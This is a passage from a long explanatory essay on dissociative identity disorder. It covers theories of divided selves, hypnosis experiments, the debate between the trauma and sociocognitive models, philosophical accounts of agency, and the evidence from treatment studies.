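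If her brain did block the signals, expectations or emotions can affect vision far more than most people would guess. But her case doesn't suggest that a blind mind and a sighted mind were present together. In a split-brain patient, the right hemisphere sees the spoon that the left hemisphere fails to see. This woman's visual response disappeared for all her identities, as if one person had lost her sight and later regained it, so a sighted identity was probably not looking on in the background.

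### Several selves, or one mistaken about herself?

The American philosopher Stephen Braude comes close to saying that the identities are separate minds. In *First Person Plural* (1991), he argues that the identities of some patients are distinct centres of self-awareness, each with experiences that it both feels and takes to be its own. When one identity has a headache, for example, another may know about the headache but think of it as somebody else's. Braude doesn't conclude that everyone's mind is a collection of such centres, since a plate can break into five pieces without having been made from five pieces. He also thinks there must be a deeper unity beneath the identities, partly because they share so many abilities, such as speaking the same language.

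The memory experiments don't refute Braude, because he distinguishes identities by which experiences they treat as their own. He could even cite the scarcity of "remember" answers as support. But a single subject with false beliefs about her memory would give the same answers. To support Braude over that view, researchers would need evidence that two identities can be aware of different things at the same time. They could ask one to hold a conversation while another used the patient's hand to solve written problems, and see whether the problems slowed the conversation. Nearly all the experiments test identities one after another, so they can't settle this.

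The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reject the idea that anyone has a self in charge. *Speaking for Our Selves* (1989) compares a human being to a termite colony, which builds an elaborate mound although no termite directs the work. A person's many mental processes also work together without a director, and the self is more like a president who speaks for a country without running everything in it. Most people develop one such self, but Humphrey and Dennett think a few may develop several, each with its own story about who it is and what has happened to it.

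Their account fits the memory results well. The storytellers share one brain, so information can pass between them, and each can omit from her story whatever belongs in another's. But the account applies only to the narrative self, as does Dennett's example of the robot novelist. A patient may have three life stories but only one subject who feels pain, just as one novelist can write the autobiographies of three imaginary people.

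On a third view, the patient is one subject who misunderstands herself. The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Steve Matthews argue that someone with DID is a single person whose ability to govern her own life is impaired. Most of the evidence favours this kind of view. Another identity's words interfere with a patient's learning, and she hesitates over details that she says mean nothing to her. Similarly, Bachrach and Huntjens report that patients describe a less clear sense of self on questionnaires than other people do, but that indirect tests don't show a difference in the structure of their self-concept.

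Humphrey and Dennett could accept nearly all of this, since the two views differ mainly on whether a sufficiently separate story deserves to be called a self. The disagreement with Braude is about facts. Two subjects might share memories, much as the Hogan twins may share what one of them sees, so shared memory doesn't prove that there is only one subject. But the twins have two brains and can be awake and doing different things at once. Nobody has found anything comparable in a person with DID, so there is little reason to count a second subject of experience.

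If this is right, Rebecca was the one who had been frightened behind the chair, and she was mistaken but not lying when she rang to apologise. Beliefs about memory may explain why she didn't recall the session, but they don't fully explain why she was so sure that she had stayed away. She may have inferred it, as P.S. did when he explained the shovel. She knew that she had gone to the hospital upset and could recall nothing after that, and not having gone in would explain both.

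## Does social expectation create divided selves?

If patients with DID are mistaken about their own memories, they may have learned as small children to keep frightening experiences apart from the rest of their lives. Or they may have picked up from therapists, films and friends the idea that someone as troubled as they are has several selves. Researchers can't assign children to different upbringings, but they can hypnotise adults, tell them what to expect, and see whether a second self appears that matches what they were told.

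### A second voice in the ice water

In the early 1970s the American psychologist Ernest Hilgard demonstrated hypnosis to a class by suggesting to a blind student that he was deaf. The student didn't react to sudden loud noises. Someone asked whether part of him might still be hearing, so Hilgard quietly told him to raise a finger if so, and the finger rose. The student then asked Hilgard to restore his hearing and explain what had happened, because he had felt his finger move without meaning to move it.

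Hilgard went on to study pain in a similar way. A typical experiment went as follows:

1. A volunteer who responds strongly to hypnosis puts her hand and forearm in ice water and rates the pain.
2. The hypnotist suggests that the arm will feel nothing. She puts it back in the water and reports little or no pain.
3. The hypnotist tells her that part of her is still aware of everything, and that it will speak when he puts his hand on her shoulder.
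4. He puts his hand there and asks for another rating. Speaking as that part, she reports considerable pain.

Hilgard called the source of the second rating the "hidden observer". It usually reported less pain than the volunteer had felt without hypnosis, and it didn't seem to suffer. Only about half of the most responsive volunteers had one. Hilgard thought that the mind contains several systems that normally share information, and that a suggestion can stop what one system registers from reaching the one that controls speech. He meant the name as a metaphor and didn't believe in a second person inside the volunteer.

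The weak point is the third step, in which the experimenter tells the volunteer what to find. In 1980 Nicholas Spanos and E. C. Hewitt gave some volunteers the usual description, but told others that their hidden part was buried so deeply that it was even less aware of the arm than they were. When speaking as the hidden part, the first group reported more pain than they had in their own voices, and the second group reported less. In a 1983 experiment, Spanos and colleagues didn't say how much the hidden part would feel, and its pain ratings were about the same as the ordinary ones.

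Spanos and colleagues studied volunteers who had hypnotic amnesia for a list of words. They told the volunteers that each hemisphere had its own hidden part, one storing the concrete words and the other the abstract words. The volunteers then recalled one kind of word when the hypnotist contacted one part, and the other kind when he contacted the other. Their brains were intact, and the division in their recall came from the instructions.

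Participants can pick up such expectations without any instruction. In a lecture, the American psychiatrist Martin Orne falsely presented stiffness of the dominant hand as a normal feature of hypnosis. Several students who heard the lecture developed this stiffness when he later hypnotised them. Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which participants can infer what result an experimenter is looking for.

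In *The hidden observer*, Kihlstrom and Barnier (2005) defend Hilgard, arguing that wording always influences what hypnotised people do and experience, so its influence on the hidden observer doesn't make the hidden observer an artefact. They also criticise a later experiment by Joseph Green and colleagues, which compared hypnotised people with people pretending to be hypnotised. When the instructions described the hidden part as less aware, the two groups responded very differently, so the hypnotised volunteers were probably doing more than pretending.

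Kihlstrom and Barnier are right that a suggested experience can be real. The painless arm is also a product of suggestion, and hypnotic pain relief affects more than what people say. *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain*, a review of research on hypnotic pain relief, describes an experiment on 15 people with chronic back pain. Under hypnosis, they reported much less pain and distress, and some of their brains' electrical responses to painful stimulation weakened.

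But Hilgard needed the hidden observer to reveal pain that was already there. If its pain ratings rise or fall depending on how it is described, they are poor evidence that the pain was there all along. The volunteer may have stopped attending to her arm in the second step and started again in the fourth, when the hypnotist asked about it. This account requires only one subject, but it doesn't explain why the pain that returns is so much less distressing, or why so many people who are responsive to hypnosis never produce a hidden observer.

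### From a hidden part to another person

In 1979 a psychologist hypnotised Kenneth Bianchi, a suspect in a series of murders in California, and asked to speak to another part of him. A personality calling himself Steve answered and confessed. The psychiatrist Martin Orne later mentioned to Bianchi that people with multiple personality, now called DID, usually have more than two personalities. A third soon appeared. Bianchi eventually pleaded guilty, and most observers concluded that he had been faking.

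Spanos and colleagues later asked students to play an accused murderer and put them through a similar interview. The hypnotist invited some of them to reveal another part of themselves. A few hints were enough for most of this group to give the part a different name, and for many to claim they didn't remember what it had said.

Unlike Bianchi and the students, most patients have no reason to pretend. The sociocognitive model, which Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues defended at length in 1999, therefore explains their symptoms without claiming that they are faking. It holds that people with real but confusing problems, such as violent mood swings, come to attribute them to separate selves under the influence of leading questions, hypnosis, films and the beliefs of those around them. The trauma model holds that severe abuse or neglect in early childhood prevents a child from integrating her experiences,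 so that some identities hold the memories of the trauma and others handle daily life.

The two models make different predictions, at least in their simplest forms:

| | Trauma model | Sociocognitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborated abuse | Independent evidence of severe early abuse for most patients | Many reports of abuse that nobody can corroborate |
| Suggestibility | Little connection with DID | Patients more suggestible or more prone to fantasy |
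| Onset | Signs of separate identities in childhood | Few clear signs before therapy or other exposure to the idea |
| Diagnosis rates | Changes as doctors get better at recognising DID | Changes with publicity and therapists' enthusiasm |
| Countries | DID wherever children suffer severe abuse | DID mainly where people know the role, in local forms |

### Abuse in the records

In *Evaluation of the evidence for the trauma and fantasy models of dissociation* (2012), Constance Dalenberg and colleagues found a consistent, moderate relationship between trauma and dissociation. The average correlation was 0.32, so trauma statistically accounted for about 10% of the variation in dissociation. But many of the studies measured dissociation with questionnaires about experiences such as feeling unreal, and someone can feel unreal without having several identities.

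Lynn, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2014), in *The Trauma Model of Dissociation*, objected that much of the evidence relies on people's own reports of abuse. In one study, dissociation correlated at 0.44 with the abuse participants reported. When a researcher who didn't know their dissociation scores rated their trauma from hospital records, the correlation was −0.21, not significantly different from zero. But hospitals miss a great deal of abuse, and Lynn and colleagues admit it isn't clear which measure was more accurate.

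Studies that follow children as they grow up rely less on adult memory, but their results are mixed. One followed children from poor families for 19 years and found modest links between trauma and dissociation in childhood, but sexual abuse did not significantly predict dissociation at 19. Another found that maltreatment confirmed by the authorities, which 18% of participants had experienced, didn't predict later dissociation either. Neither study had enough people with DID to show what causes it.

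The most striking support for the trauma model comes from 12 murderers with DID, whom Dorothy Otnow Lewis and colleagues described in 1997. The researchers found outside evidence of severe abuse in 11 cases and early signs of dissociation in all 12. Many of the men also had handwriting that changed markedly from one document to another. The murderers tended to play down the abuse or not remember it, which is hard to explain if they had invented it as an excuse. Lynn and colleagues object that the documentation was sometimes vague, and murderers are not typical patients.

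In *Reality versus fantasy* (2014), Dalenberg and colleagues replied that their critics had conceded that trauma is a causal risk factor for dissociation. The critics, Lynn and colleagues, had written only that trauma "may play a causal role", but neither side now treats the relationship as coincidence. Showing that DID requires trauma would be harder. In one study that Lynn and colleagues cite, 24% of patients with dissociative disorders reported no trauma or neglect, though some may have forgotten it or preferred not to say.

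### How suggestible are the patients?

People can acquire false memories. In 14 studies, researchers encouraged participants to think about childhood events that had never happened, such as a ride in a hot-air balloon, and an average of 36% came to remember the event at least partly. Lynn and colleagues infer that months or years of suggestive therapy could produce a false or exaggerated history of abuse. Years of abuse would be much more to falsely remember than a balloon ride, but therapy also lasts much longer than an experiment.

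Elke Geraerts and colleagues provided more direct evidence about therapy in 2007. They were able to corroborate memories of sexual abuse that had returned outside therapy about as often as memories that people had always had, but they corroborated none that had surfaced during suggestive therapy. Lack of corroboration doesn't prove that a memory is false, but the difference is a good reason to distrust suggestive therapy.

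It is less clear that dissociative people are unusually easy to mislead. Of the 47 correlations that Dalenberg and colleagues collected between dissociation and false memory or suggestibility, only a fifth reached 0.3 and none reached 0.5. Lynn and colleagues combined six other studies and got an average of 0.30, close to the figure for trauma. But most of those six studies used a revised questionnaire, and Dalenberg and colleagues replied that it shares less than 10% of its variance with the original.

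Proneness to fantasy may matter more. Among 1,229 men in treatment for substance abuse, dissociation correlated at 0.41 with fantasy proneness and at 0.26 with child abuse. Lynn and colleagues also tested two causal models on data from several studies. In one, trauma led to dissociation and then to fantasy. In the other, dissociation and fantasy inflated reports of trauma. Neither model fitted the data acceptably.

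These results mostly concern people without DID. In 2016 Eline Vissia and colleagues compared women with DID, women with post-traumatic stress disorder, and healthy women, some of whom simulated DID. The women with DID reported the most trauma. They were not more suggestible or prone to false memories, although the simplest form of the sociocognitive model would predict that they would be. The model could still be correct, because someone of average suggestibility may adopt an idea that her therapist repeats for years.

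### Before therapy, and outside America

Most patients say that their first symptoms appeared between the ages of five and eight, according to Bachrach and Huntjens, but no study has followed people from before they developed DID. Lilienfeld and colleagues argued that most patients show few clear signs of separate identities before treatment, and that the number of identities often grows during it. Supporters of the trauma model answer that patients hide their identities until they trust someone. A therapist's notes would look very similar whether the therapist was gradually discovering identities or encouraging them, so only observations from before therapy can separate the two explanations. Hardly any such observations exist outside a few collections such as Lewis's.

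Diagnoses of multiple personality rose too quickly for changes in child abuse to explain the increase. Critics of the trauma model cite estimates of 79 well-documented cases worldwide by 1970, about 6,000 by 1986 and 40,000 by 1998. *Sybil*, a bestseller about a woman with 16 personalities, came out in 1973 and became a television film in 1976. But the American psychiatric manual also made multiple personality a separate diagnosis in 1980, and doctors were beginning to take child abuse more seriously, so some of the increase may come from patients whom earlier doctors had missed.

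The diagnoses were also concentrated among a few doctors. In a Swiss survey published in 1992, 90% of psychiatrists had never seen a case, while three had each seen more than twenty. Patients may have sought out these three as specialists. The survey can't show whether the three psychiatrists were better at recognising DID or more likely to encourage it.

A Turkish survey fits neither model well. In 2007 Vedat Şar and colleagues reported that 1.1% of the 628 women they interviewed in one city met the criteria for DID. That is about the same rate as in North America, although the women had presumably had much less exposure to books and films about the disorder. Yet 39% of those with any dissociative disorder reported no abuse or neglect. Lynn and colleagues acknowledge that Turkish women may be reluctant to report abuse. The questions in a diagnostic interview may also suggest the idea of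 separate identities.

### Women who practised having two identities

If DID is a role, healthy people might be able to learn it well enough to reproduce patients' bodily responses. *Fact or Factitious?* (Reinders, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012) tested this by comparing the 11 patients from the team's earlier brain scans with 18 healthy women who learned to simulate two identities. Ten of the simulators were highly prone to fantasy and eight were not.

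Each simulator chose the most painful memory of her life. For at least two weeks, with a researcher coaching her by telephone, she practised switching between an identity that relived the memory and one that hardly responded to it. In the scanner, she listened in each identity to two-minute recordings about the painful memory and a neutral one, as the patients had.

The simulators did not reproduce the patients' pattern. For example, the difference in heart rate between identities differed between patients and fantasy-prone simulators (p = 0.002). The comparison with the other simulators was less certain (p = 0.010) because it missed the threshold of 0.0083 that the researchers used to allow for the number of tests. Blood flow in several parts of the brain also differed between patients and both groups of simulators. If anything, the fantasy-prone women simulated the patients' pattern less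 well than the other simulators did.

Reinders and colleagues concluded that DID does not have a sociocultural origin, but their experiment can't establish that. The simulators had almost no history of trauma, so their painful memories were probably much milder than the patients', which could explain some of the difference in heart rate. A fairer comparison would use women with post-traumatic stress disorder who practised the same two roles.

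A separate group of 42 patients averaged 9.8 on the fantasy questionnaire, a score Reinders and colleagues describe as close to normal. But they had counted simulators as highly fantasy-prone from a score of about 10, and the patients' scores varied so widely that many must have been above that cutoff.

Lynn and colleagues raise a more basic objection: the simulators knew they were acting. They think patients act out the role spontaneously and come to believe it. They point out that people who believe aliens have abducted them also show strong physical reactions when they recall the supposed abduction. The experiment is good evidence that patients aren't doing what the coached volunteers did, but it doesn't show where patients got the idea that they were several people.

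A socially learned response can be involuntary. Someone who realises she has worn jeans to a formal funeral may blush, even though the dress code is a convention and she badly wants not to. Similarly, the suffering of people with DID would be just as real if they had learned all their identities from films. Bachrach and Huntjens report that people with DID can be up to 50% more impaired than people with other psychiatric disorders, and are at higher risk of self-harm and repeated suicide attempts.

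### Models with several causes

Supporters of the two models now disagree less about trauma, and they agree that patients are wrong to think they are more than one person. *Dissociation and Dissociative Disorders Reconsidered* (2022), by Steven Lynn and several co-authors, argues that neither model is satisfactory alone. It describes dissociation as a failure of normally useful systems and proposes that several problems interact, including poor sleep, difficulty controlling emotions, and mistakes about where a thought or memory came from.

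On an account like this, a woman who sleeps badly after years of abuse may have abrupt changes of mood and memories that feel unreal. If she then learns to think of the moods as people, she may stop trying to recall memories that seem to belong to someone else. Social learning would help to explain why her distress, which is partly due to the abuse, takes the form of several selves.

The schema mode model, which Bachrach and Huntjens describe in their 2025 review, also combines the two approaches. In this model, everyone has different states, such as feeling like a frightened child or avoiding all feeling. People with DID switch between states more abruptly, and beliefs about memory and the self make the states seem like separate individuals.

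Such models are weak because they allow for so many causes that almost any patient's history will fit. They need to predict who will develop separate identities and who will have only nightmares or a sense of unreality. Clinicians still disagree. *The Overlap of Dissociative Identity Disorder and Narcissistic Features in an Adolescent*, a case report from August 2026, calls the trauma model the most widely accepted. *Stuck between a rock and an unnecessarily hard place*, an interview study of psychiatric inpatients published a month earlier, says that culture may influence how dissociation is expressed even when severe trauma is involved.

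### Spirits and invited companions

In many societies, people understand a second self as a being that has entered them from outside. Pierorazio, Dardis and Brand (2023), in *Contextualizing Dissociation and Dissociative Disorders*, write that dissociation varies by culture, and that people in Eastern countries may experience it as possession more often than people in the West do. An American patient may say that a frightened little girl lives inside her, while a possessed woman may speak as an ancestor or a god.

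The anthropologist Janice Boddy studied a village in northern Sudan where more than 40% of women who had ever married said that spirits called *zar* possessed them. Most of the spirits were foreigners, including Ethiopians and Europeans, and had foreign tastes in clothes and drink. At ceremonies, people asked a spirit what it wanted and bargained with it to leave the woman in peace. They treated the spirit as a person who could make an agreement and be blamed for breaking it. We can't tell from the bargaining whether the spirit was also a separate subject of experience.

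Possession can also be linked to trauma. In Uganda, Marjolein van Duijl and colleagues compared 119 people who had sought help for spirit possession with 71 healthy people from the same area. The possessed group reported more traumatic events and more dissociation. This is what we would expect if trauma makes some people vulnerable to possession and their culture provides the idea of a spirit. But everyone in the possessed group was suffering enough to visit a healer, and trauma may be less common among people who welcome possession as part of their religion.

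Some people on internet forums deliberately create a "tulpa", an imagined companion that seems to think for itself. The word comes from Tibetan, by way of Western occultists. Tulpa creators choose the companion's character and talk to it every day, often for weeks or months, until it seems to answer without their choosing the words. Samuel Veissière, an anthropologist who surveyed and interviewed them, found that they generally described their tulpas as good company and felt less lonely.

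If these reports are accurate, neither abuse nor a therapist is necessary for someone to experience a second self. That would fit George Herbert Mead's view that multiple personality is in a sense normal. But most tulpas don't take control of the body or leave gaps in memory, so they resemble only part of DID. The participants also volunteered, and people who practised for months and heard nothing had little reason to stay on the forums. The reports therefore show that some people can create a tulpa, but not that most people could.

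### How a diagnosis changes the people who receive it

Unlike electrons, people often know how others classify them and may change as a result. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking called this "looping". For example, doctors describe a kind of patient. People who hear the description begin to see themselves in it and behave a little differently, so the doctors have to revise the description to fit them.

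Multiple personality was one of Hacking's main examples. Nineteenth-century doctors usually described patients with two or three personalities. By the late 1980s, patients in one large American group averaged about sixteen, and many of these identities were children or claimed to remember abuse. Patients learned from earlier cases what a multiple was like, and therapists who had treated these patients expected later ones to be similar. In 1994 the American diagnostic manual replaced "multiple personality disorder" with "dissociative identity disorder", partly to discourage the idea that patients contain several complete people.

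Hacking thought that looping can also change how people understand their past. A woman who learns the concept of an alternate identity may look back on a day she can hardly remember and decide that someone else was in control. This new story about the day may change how she behaves. Looping therefore affects the narrative self most directly.

Pietkiewicz, Bańbura-Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting False-Positive and Imitated Dissociative Identity Disorder*, interviewed people who seem to have changed in this way. They assessed 85 people with many dissociative symptoms and studied six women who had been diagnosed with DID but, in the researchers' judgement, didn't have it. The women identified with the diagnosis, used the idea of separate parts to explain their inner conflicts, and discussed their parts with other people. What they learned about DID affected the symptoms they presented.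 When the researchers ruled out DID, the women were disappointed or angry.

A sample of six women is too small to show how common this is. The researchers also chose women who didn't seem to have genuine DID, but there is no obvious reason why the same thing couldn't happen to a woman who does have it. She can read the same books, and she may need an explanation even more.

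## Can the parts of a divided mind cooperate without merging?

The hemispheres of a split-brain patient have to share one body, and so do the identities of a patient with DID. Therapists have often tried to merge those identities. But two people can carry a sofa downstairs without becoming one person, so it might be enough for the parts of a divided mind to work together as one agent, a system that forms intentions and acts on them.

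### What makes an agent one agent?

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Christine Korsgaard (1989) argues that people are unified because they have to act and have only one body to act with. She asks readers to imagine that the two halves of their brain disagree about what to do, and that each sends its own orders to the limbs. Neither half would achieve anything until they agreed. People also make decisions from a single point of view. Someone torn between a walk and a nap looks for reasons to choose one, rather than waiting to see which desire is stronger, as if she were something over and above both desires.

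Korsgaard thinks this unity needs no deeper basis, such as a soul. She compares a person to a state, which exists because its citizens have adopted a way to settle conflicts and make decisions. Her argument also covers unity over time, because careers and friendships take years. She writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead".

Korsgaard says that two people who communicate well can become a single agent for a particular activity. On this view, the parts of a mind could also form one agent without sharing their experiences.

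One objection is that a body can do more than one thing at a time. In a footnote, Korsgaard mentions a split-brain patient who reached out to hug his wife with one hand while the other tried to push her away. She cites him to show that her imagined disagreement could really happen, but his case also shows that a body can act without its parts first agreeing. If a patient's left hand pockets some sweets while the right hand pays for the groceries, the two actions don't even conflict.

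Korsgaard could reply that nobody can live like that for long. Some split-brain patients needed several hours to buy groceries, which suggests that people badly need unified control of action, though it doesn't show that they always have it. Korsgaard also wrote that split-brain patients' lack of integration shows up only in experiments, which isn't true of the patients whose hands turned taps on and off at home.

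Korsgaard's account of consciousness is less convincing. She holds that the unity of consciousness is a case of the unity of agency, and consists in being able to coordinate conscious activities. That may be a good account of access unity, but it leaves out phenomenal unity, since people carrying a sofa together may coordinate perfectly while each feels only the ache in their own back.

In *The Bounds of Agency*, the American philosopher Carol Rovane (1997) argues that a person exists wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity within one point of view. Roughly, this means making one's beliefs consistent, weighing one's aims against one another and acting on the result. A review of the book in *Metapsychology* contrasts this with Locke's view, which defined a person by the unity of consciousness. For Rovane, a commitment to shared projects unifies a person, so several human beings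 could form one person, and one human being could contain several.

Suppose one of a patient's identities is training as a nurse and another plays in a band. If each considers only her own aims when deciding what to do, they could count as two persons. But if they decide to save for a house and work out how by weighing the nursing course against the band, they have begun to act as one person, even if they still feel separate.

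One objection to Rovane's view is that it makes escaping responsibility too easy. If the musician borrows money and the nurse refuses any part in her projects, the nurse is a different person and owes nothing. Rovane could accept this and say that the lender should deal with the musician. But the nurse may then spend the musician's wages, and the lender can't make one of them pay without the other. This is partly why people hold a whole human being to account.

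### A bargain with one's future self

Korsgaard explains why parts need to cooperate, and Rovane describes what their cooperation would involve. Neither explains how parts that want different things come to agree. The American psychiatrist George Ainslie offers an explanation in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), though the parts he describes are one person's interests at different times.

Ainslie starts from evidence that people and animals value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and that its value falls steeply at first and then levels off. A simple formula with this shape is

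value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

Suppose a woman can have a reward worth 50 on day 10, or one worth 100 a day and a half later. On day 0, the two are worth

- 50 / (1 + 10) = 4.5
- 100 / (1 + 11.5) = 8.0

so she plans to wait for the larger one. On day 10, they are worth

- 50 / (1 + 0) = 50
- 100 / (1 + 1.5) = 40

so she takes the smaller one. She has learned nothing new about either reward. Her preference reverses half a day before the smaller reward is due, just because it is now so close. If the value of a reward fell by the same percentage for each day of delay, her preference would never reverse.

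Ainslie treats the woman who made the plan and the woman who breaks it as having competing interests. The earlier one can't punish the later one, though she may be able to tie her hands, for example by giving a friend the key to the drinks cabinet. But the later one may also realise that she will face the same choice again, and that what she does now is the best guide to what she will do then. Suppose there are five such choices, five days apart, and on day 10 she expects to make them all in the same way:

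- Smaller rewards: 50 × (1 + 1/6 + 1/11 + 1/16 + 1/21) = 68.4
- Larger rewards: 100 × (1/2.5 + 1/7.5 + 1/12.5 + 1/17.5 + 1/22.5) = 71.5

Now she waits. Four choices would be enough to persuade her, but three wouldn't, because she would still value the smaller rewards more (62.9 versus 61.3).

In Ainslie's view, willpower is a bargain of this kind. Each interest keeps a rule because breaking it would make later interests less likely to keep it. This explains why "just this once" is tempting. If today's drink doesn't count as a precedent, the woman can have it and still expect to stay sober next week. It also suggests "never drink" is an easier rule to keep than "drink sensibly", because an exception to "never drink" is harder to disguise.

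Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2001 Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, in money or pizza. The students were more willing to wait when they considered a choice together with similar future choices. The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that today's choice may be evidence of what the woman will do next time without affecting it. If she is going to wait next time anyway, she might as well take the 50 today. Ainslie can answer that today's choice does affect the next one, because someone who has just broken a rule trusts it less and so has less reason to keep it.

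Ainslie's model describes interests that take turns, each remembering what the last one did, so it doesn't fit parts that exist at the same time. When one hand turns on a tap and the other turns it off, neither hemisphere is waiting for its turn or setting a precedent for its own later choices.

The sums also work only because the woman wants both rewards on day 10 as well as on day 0. If one part of a patient wants to smoke and another wants to stop, considering five cigarettes together won't help, because one part will want all five and the other none. The parts would have to communicate to agree on a trade, such as one cigarette after lunch and none in the evening.

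Alternate identities fit the model better because they mostly take turns. An identity who spends the rent money may face the consequences when she next appears. But unless the identities differ mainly in patience, they too would have to trade.

### Four conditions for cooperation

Two sisters who share a car can cooperate if they meet four conditions. They need information, such as how much petrol is left. Both must lose out if the car breaks down. Each must know that the other drives it, since otherwise she won't understand why the petrol keeps running out. And they need a way to make agreements and keep them.

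No experiment has compared separated hemispheres with alternate identities on these conditions. The comparison below is an inference from research on each group separately.

| Condition | Separated hemispheres | Alternate identities |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information | Partial, but usually enough for daily life | More than patients believe |
| Shared fate | Yes, because they share a body | Yes, but some identities deny it |
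| Recognising the other as other | Probably not | Often, but some identities seem unaware of others |
| Making and keeping agreements | No good evidence of this | Possible, but hard to enforce |

In the guessing game, JW's left hand helped him name a number, but this doesn't show that either hemisphere recognised a partner. If Schechter is right that the hemispheres can't tell themselves apart, neither can make the other a promise. Yet they usually cooperate well, most likely because they seldom need to bargain. They have the same habits and most of the same aims, and each quickly feels what the other does with the body. In Korsgaard's example, if the left hemisphere turns the neck to look at something, the right one feels the tug and looks too.

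Alternate identities seem better equipped to bargain, but they are often in conflict. This may be partly because an identity who believes she has her own body sees no reason to look after the one she shares. Thinking of another identity as "you" makes it possible to strike a deal with her, but it may also worsen the conflict by making it possible to blame her, hide things from her or want to be rid of her.

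Most of the evidence suggests that someone with DID is one subject who misunderstands herself. If so, an agreement between her identities is a resolution she makes with herself. Ainslie's point about precedents would then mean that each broken agreement makes the next one harder to keep.

### Fusion, cooperation or neither?

Many therapists who specialise in DID follow the advice of the International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation. The society's current guidelines for professionals are its *Guidelines for Treating Dissociative Identity Disorder in Adults* (2011). They describe "fusion" as the point when two or more identities stop feeling separate, and "final fusion" as the point when the patient feels like a single self. They cite the psychiatrist Richard Kluft's view that final fusion is the most stable outcome.

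But the guidelines also say that many patients won't achieve fusion or don't want it, and that a cooperative arrangement between identities may be more realistic for them. They warn that these patients may be more likely to relapse under stress. That warning is plausible but rests on clinical experience, not a controlled comparison.

Therapists who follow the guidelines talk to the identities and encourage them to negotiate. For example, a therapist may suggest that the patient's "angry part" could agree to stop some of its dangerous behaviour if she acknowledges what it feels. Patients may also make safety agreements, promising not to harm themselves for a set period. The therapist tries to ensure that every identity accepts the agreement. The therapist also keeps track of when it expires and insists that the identities follow its intent, because any wording has loopholes.

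The guidelines tell therapists to treat the identities as parts of one person and to hold the whole patient responsible for what any identity does, even if she doesn't remember it. If one identity borrows money, another can't disown the debt. The guidelines also advise therapists not to suggest new identities, name identities that have no name, or tell patients to get rid of the ones they have.

Roepke and colleagues worry that therapy of this kind can make patients feel more divided. They want therapists to take a patient's experience seriously without doing anything that develops her identities further or attributing her symptoms to different identities. They also think therapists should correct the false belief that memories don't pass between identities. They would aim to strengthen a coherent sense of identity and treat problems that have proven therapies, such as post-traumatic stress.

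The two sides agree that the patient is one person and that therapists shouldn't encourage new identities. They disagree about whether talking to the existing ones helps to unite them or keeps them apart. No trial has tested this by assigning some patients to therapists who address the identities and others to therapists who don't. According to Roepke and colleagues, there are no evidence-based guidelines for treating DID.

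One newer treatment goes against the ISSTD's advice by having patients say goodbye to their identities. After intensive work on traumatic memories, the patient imagines each identity in turn, thanks it for helping her survive, tells it that she can now manage alone and waves goodbye. Bachrach and Huntjens report that one patient no longer met the criteria for DID after treatment or six months later. A single case can't show that the farewell was responsible, but it suggests that saying goodbye to identities isn't always harmful.

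### What happens to patients in treatment

In the usual three-phase treatment, patients first learn to stay safe and control their symptoms, then work through traumatic memories, and finally work on integrating their identities. Treatment is slow, and many patients drop out. In one study that Bachrach and Huntjens cite, patients in the final phase had already spent an average of 8.4 years with their current therapist. In two other studies, the dropout rates were 60% and 68%.

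The largest study of this treatment followed 226 patients with DID or a similar disorder for 30 months. Their average score on a dissociation questionnaire fell from 35.4 to 28.8 out of 100. That is a small improvement, and without a comparison group the researchers couldn't tell whether therapy had caused it.

Myrick, Webermann and colleagues (2017), in *Six-year follow-up of the treatment of patients with dissociative disorders study*, went back to the therapists who had taken part in this research. By then 39 patients had left treatment:

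- 15 had left for practical reasons, such as moving house, lack of money or illness.
- 9 had left for psychological reasons, for example because they felt that therapy wasn't helping.
- 5 had finished successfully with their identities fully integrated.
- 5 had finished successfully without full integration.

Most of the others had died or left for reasons that the published summary doesn't specify.

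As many of these patients succeeded without fusion as with it. But five patients in each group are far too few to show that the two outcomes are equally likely. The researchers also didn't follow the patients after they left, so nobody knows which group stayed well.

Patients who were still in treatment were functioning better and going into hospital less often. But only 61 of the original 295 therapists provided usable information about such patients, and patients who were doing badly may have been more likely to leave. The therapists were also judging the results of their own work.

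Randomised trials give better evidence about cause and effect. In *Group treatment for complex dissociative disorders*, Bækkelund, Ulvenes and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 59 patients to individual therapy with or without 20 group sessions meant to stabilise them. Dissociation didn't improve in either condition. Reviewers disagree about the effect on daily functioning. Bachrach and Huntjens report a somewhat larger improvement with the group sessions, while Roepke and colleagues report no effect.

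A larger trial had better results. Brand, Schielke and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial Assists Individuals With Complex Trauma and Dissociation*, tested Finding Solid Ground, an online programme that patients use alongside ordinary therapy. Its 30 topics include staying aware of the present, telling it apart from the past, and finding safer ways to cope with distress. The researchers randomly assigned 149 patients to start immediately and 142 to wait six months. Slightly more than half the patients had DID.

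Over six months, the average score for post-traumatic symptoms fell from 56.9 to 48.4 in the group with access to the programme and from 57.3 to 56.5 in the waiting group. Patients with access also became better at managing emotions and more compassionate towards themselves. Their dissociation scores fell from 44.0 to 39.0, compared with 44.0 to 42.9 in the waiting group, but this difference was not statistically significant. The programme therefore helped patients live with their symptoms, but the trial didn't establish that it reduced dissociation.

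Brand and colleagues' results were interim. Of the 291 patients, 156 had completed the six-month survey, 61 were due to complete it but hadn't, and 74 weren't due yet. At twelve months, 87 had completed the survey and 91 were due to but hadn't. If patients who were struggling were less likely to reply, the true benefits may be smaller than reported.

In March 2026, Bethany Brand told Lisa Danylchuk in the podcast episode *Finding Solid Ground* that the final paper was still unwritten. Brand also said that the proportion of patients with a reliable improvement, including in dissociation, had doubled once they started the programme, but she gave no figures. The programme includes little about patients' parts until late on, because the topic can bring up traumatic memories. It encourages parts to communicate and compromise, but the trial didn't test whether that advice helps.

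Schema therapy for DID instead uses the schema mode model. Patients learn to see their identities as "modes", the changing states that everyone has. The therapist helps them notice when they change mode, meet the needs of the vulnerable modes and challenge the punitive ones. The full course takes 222 sessions over just over three years.

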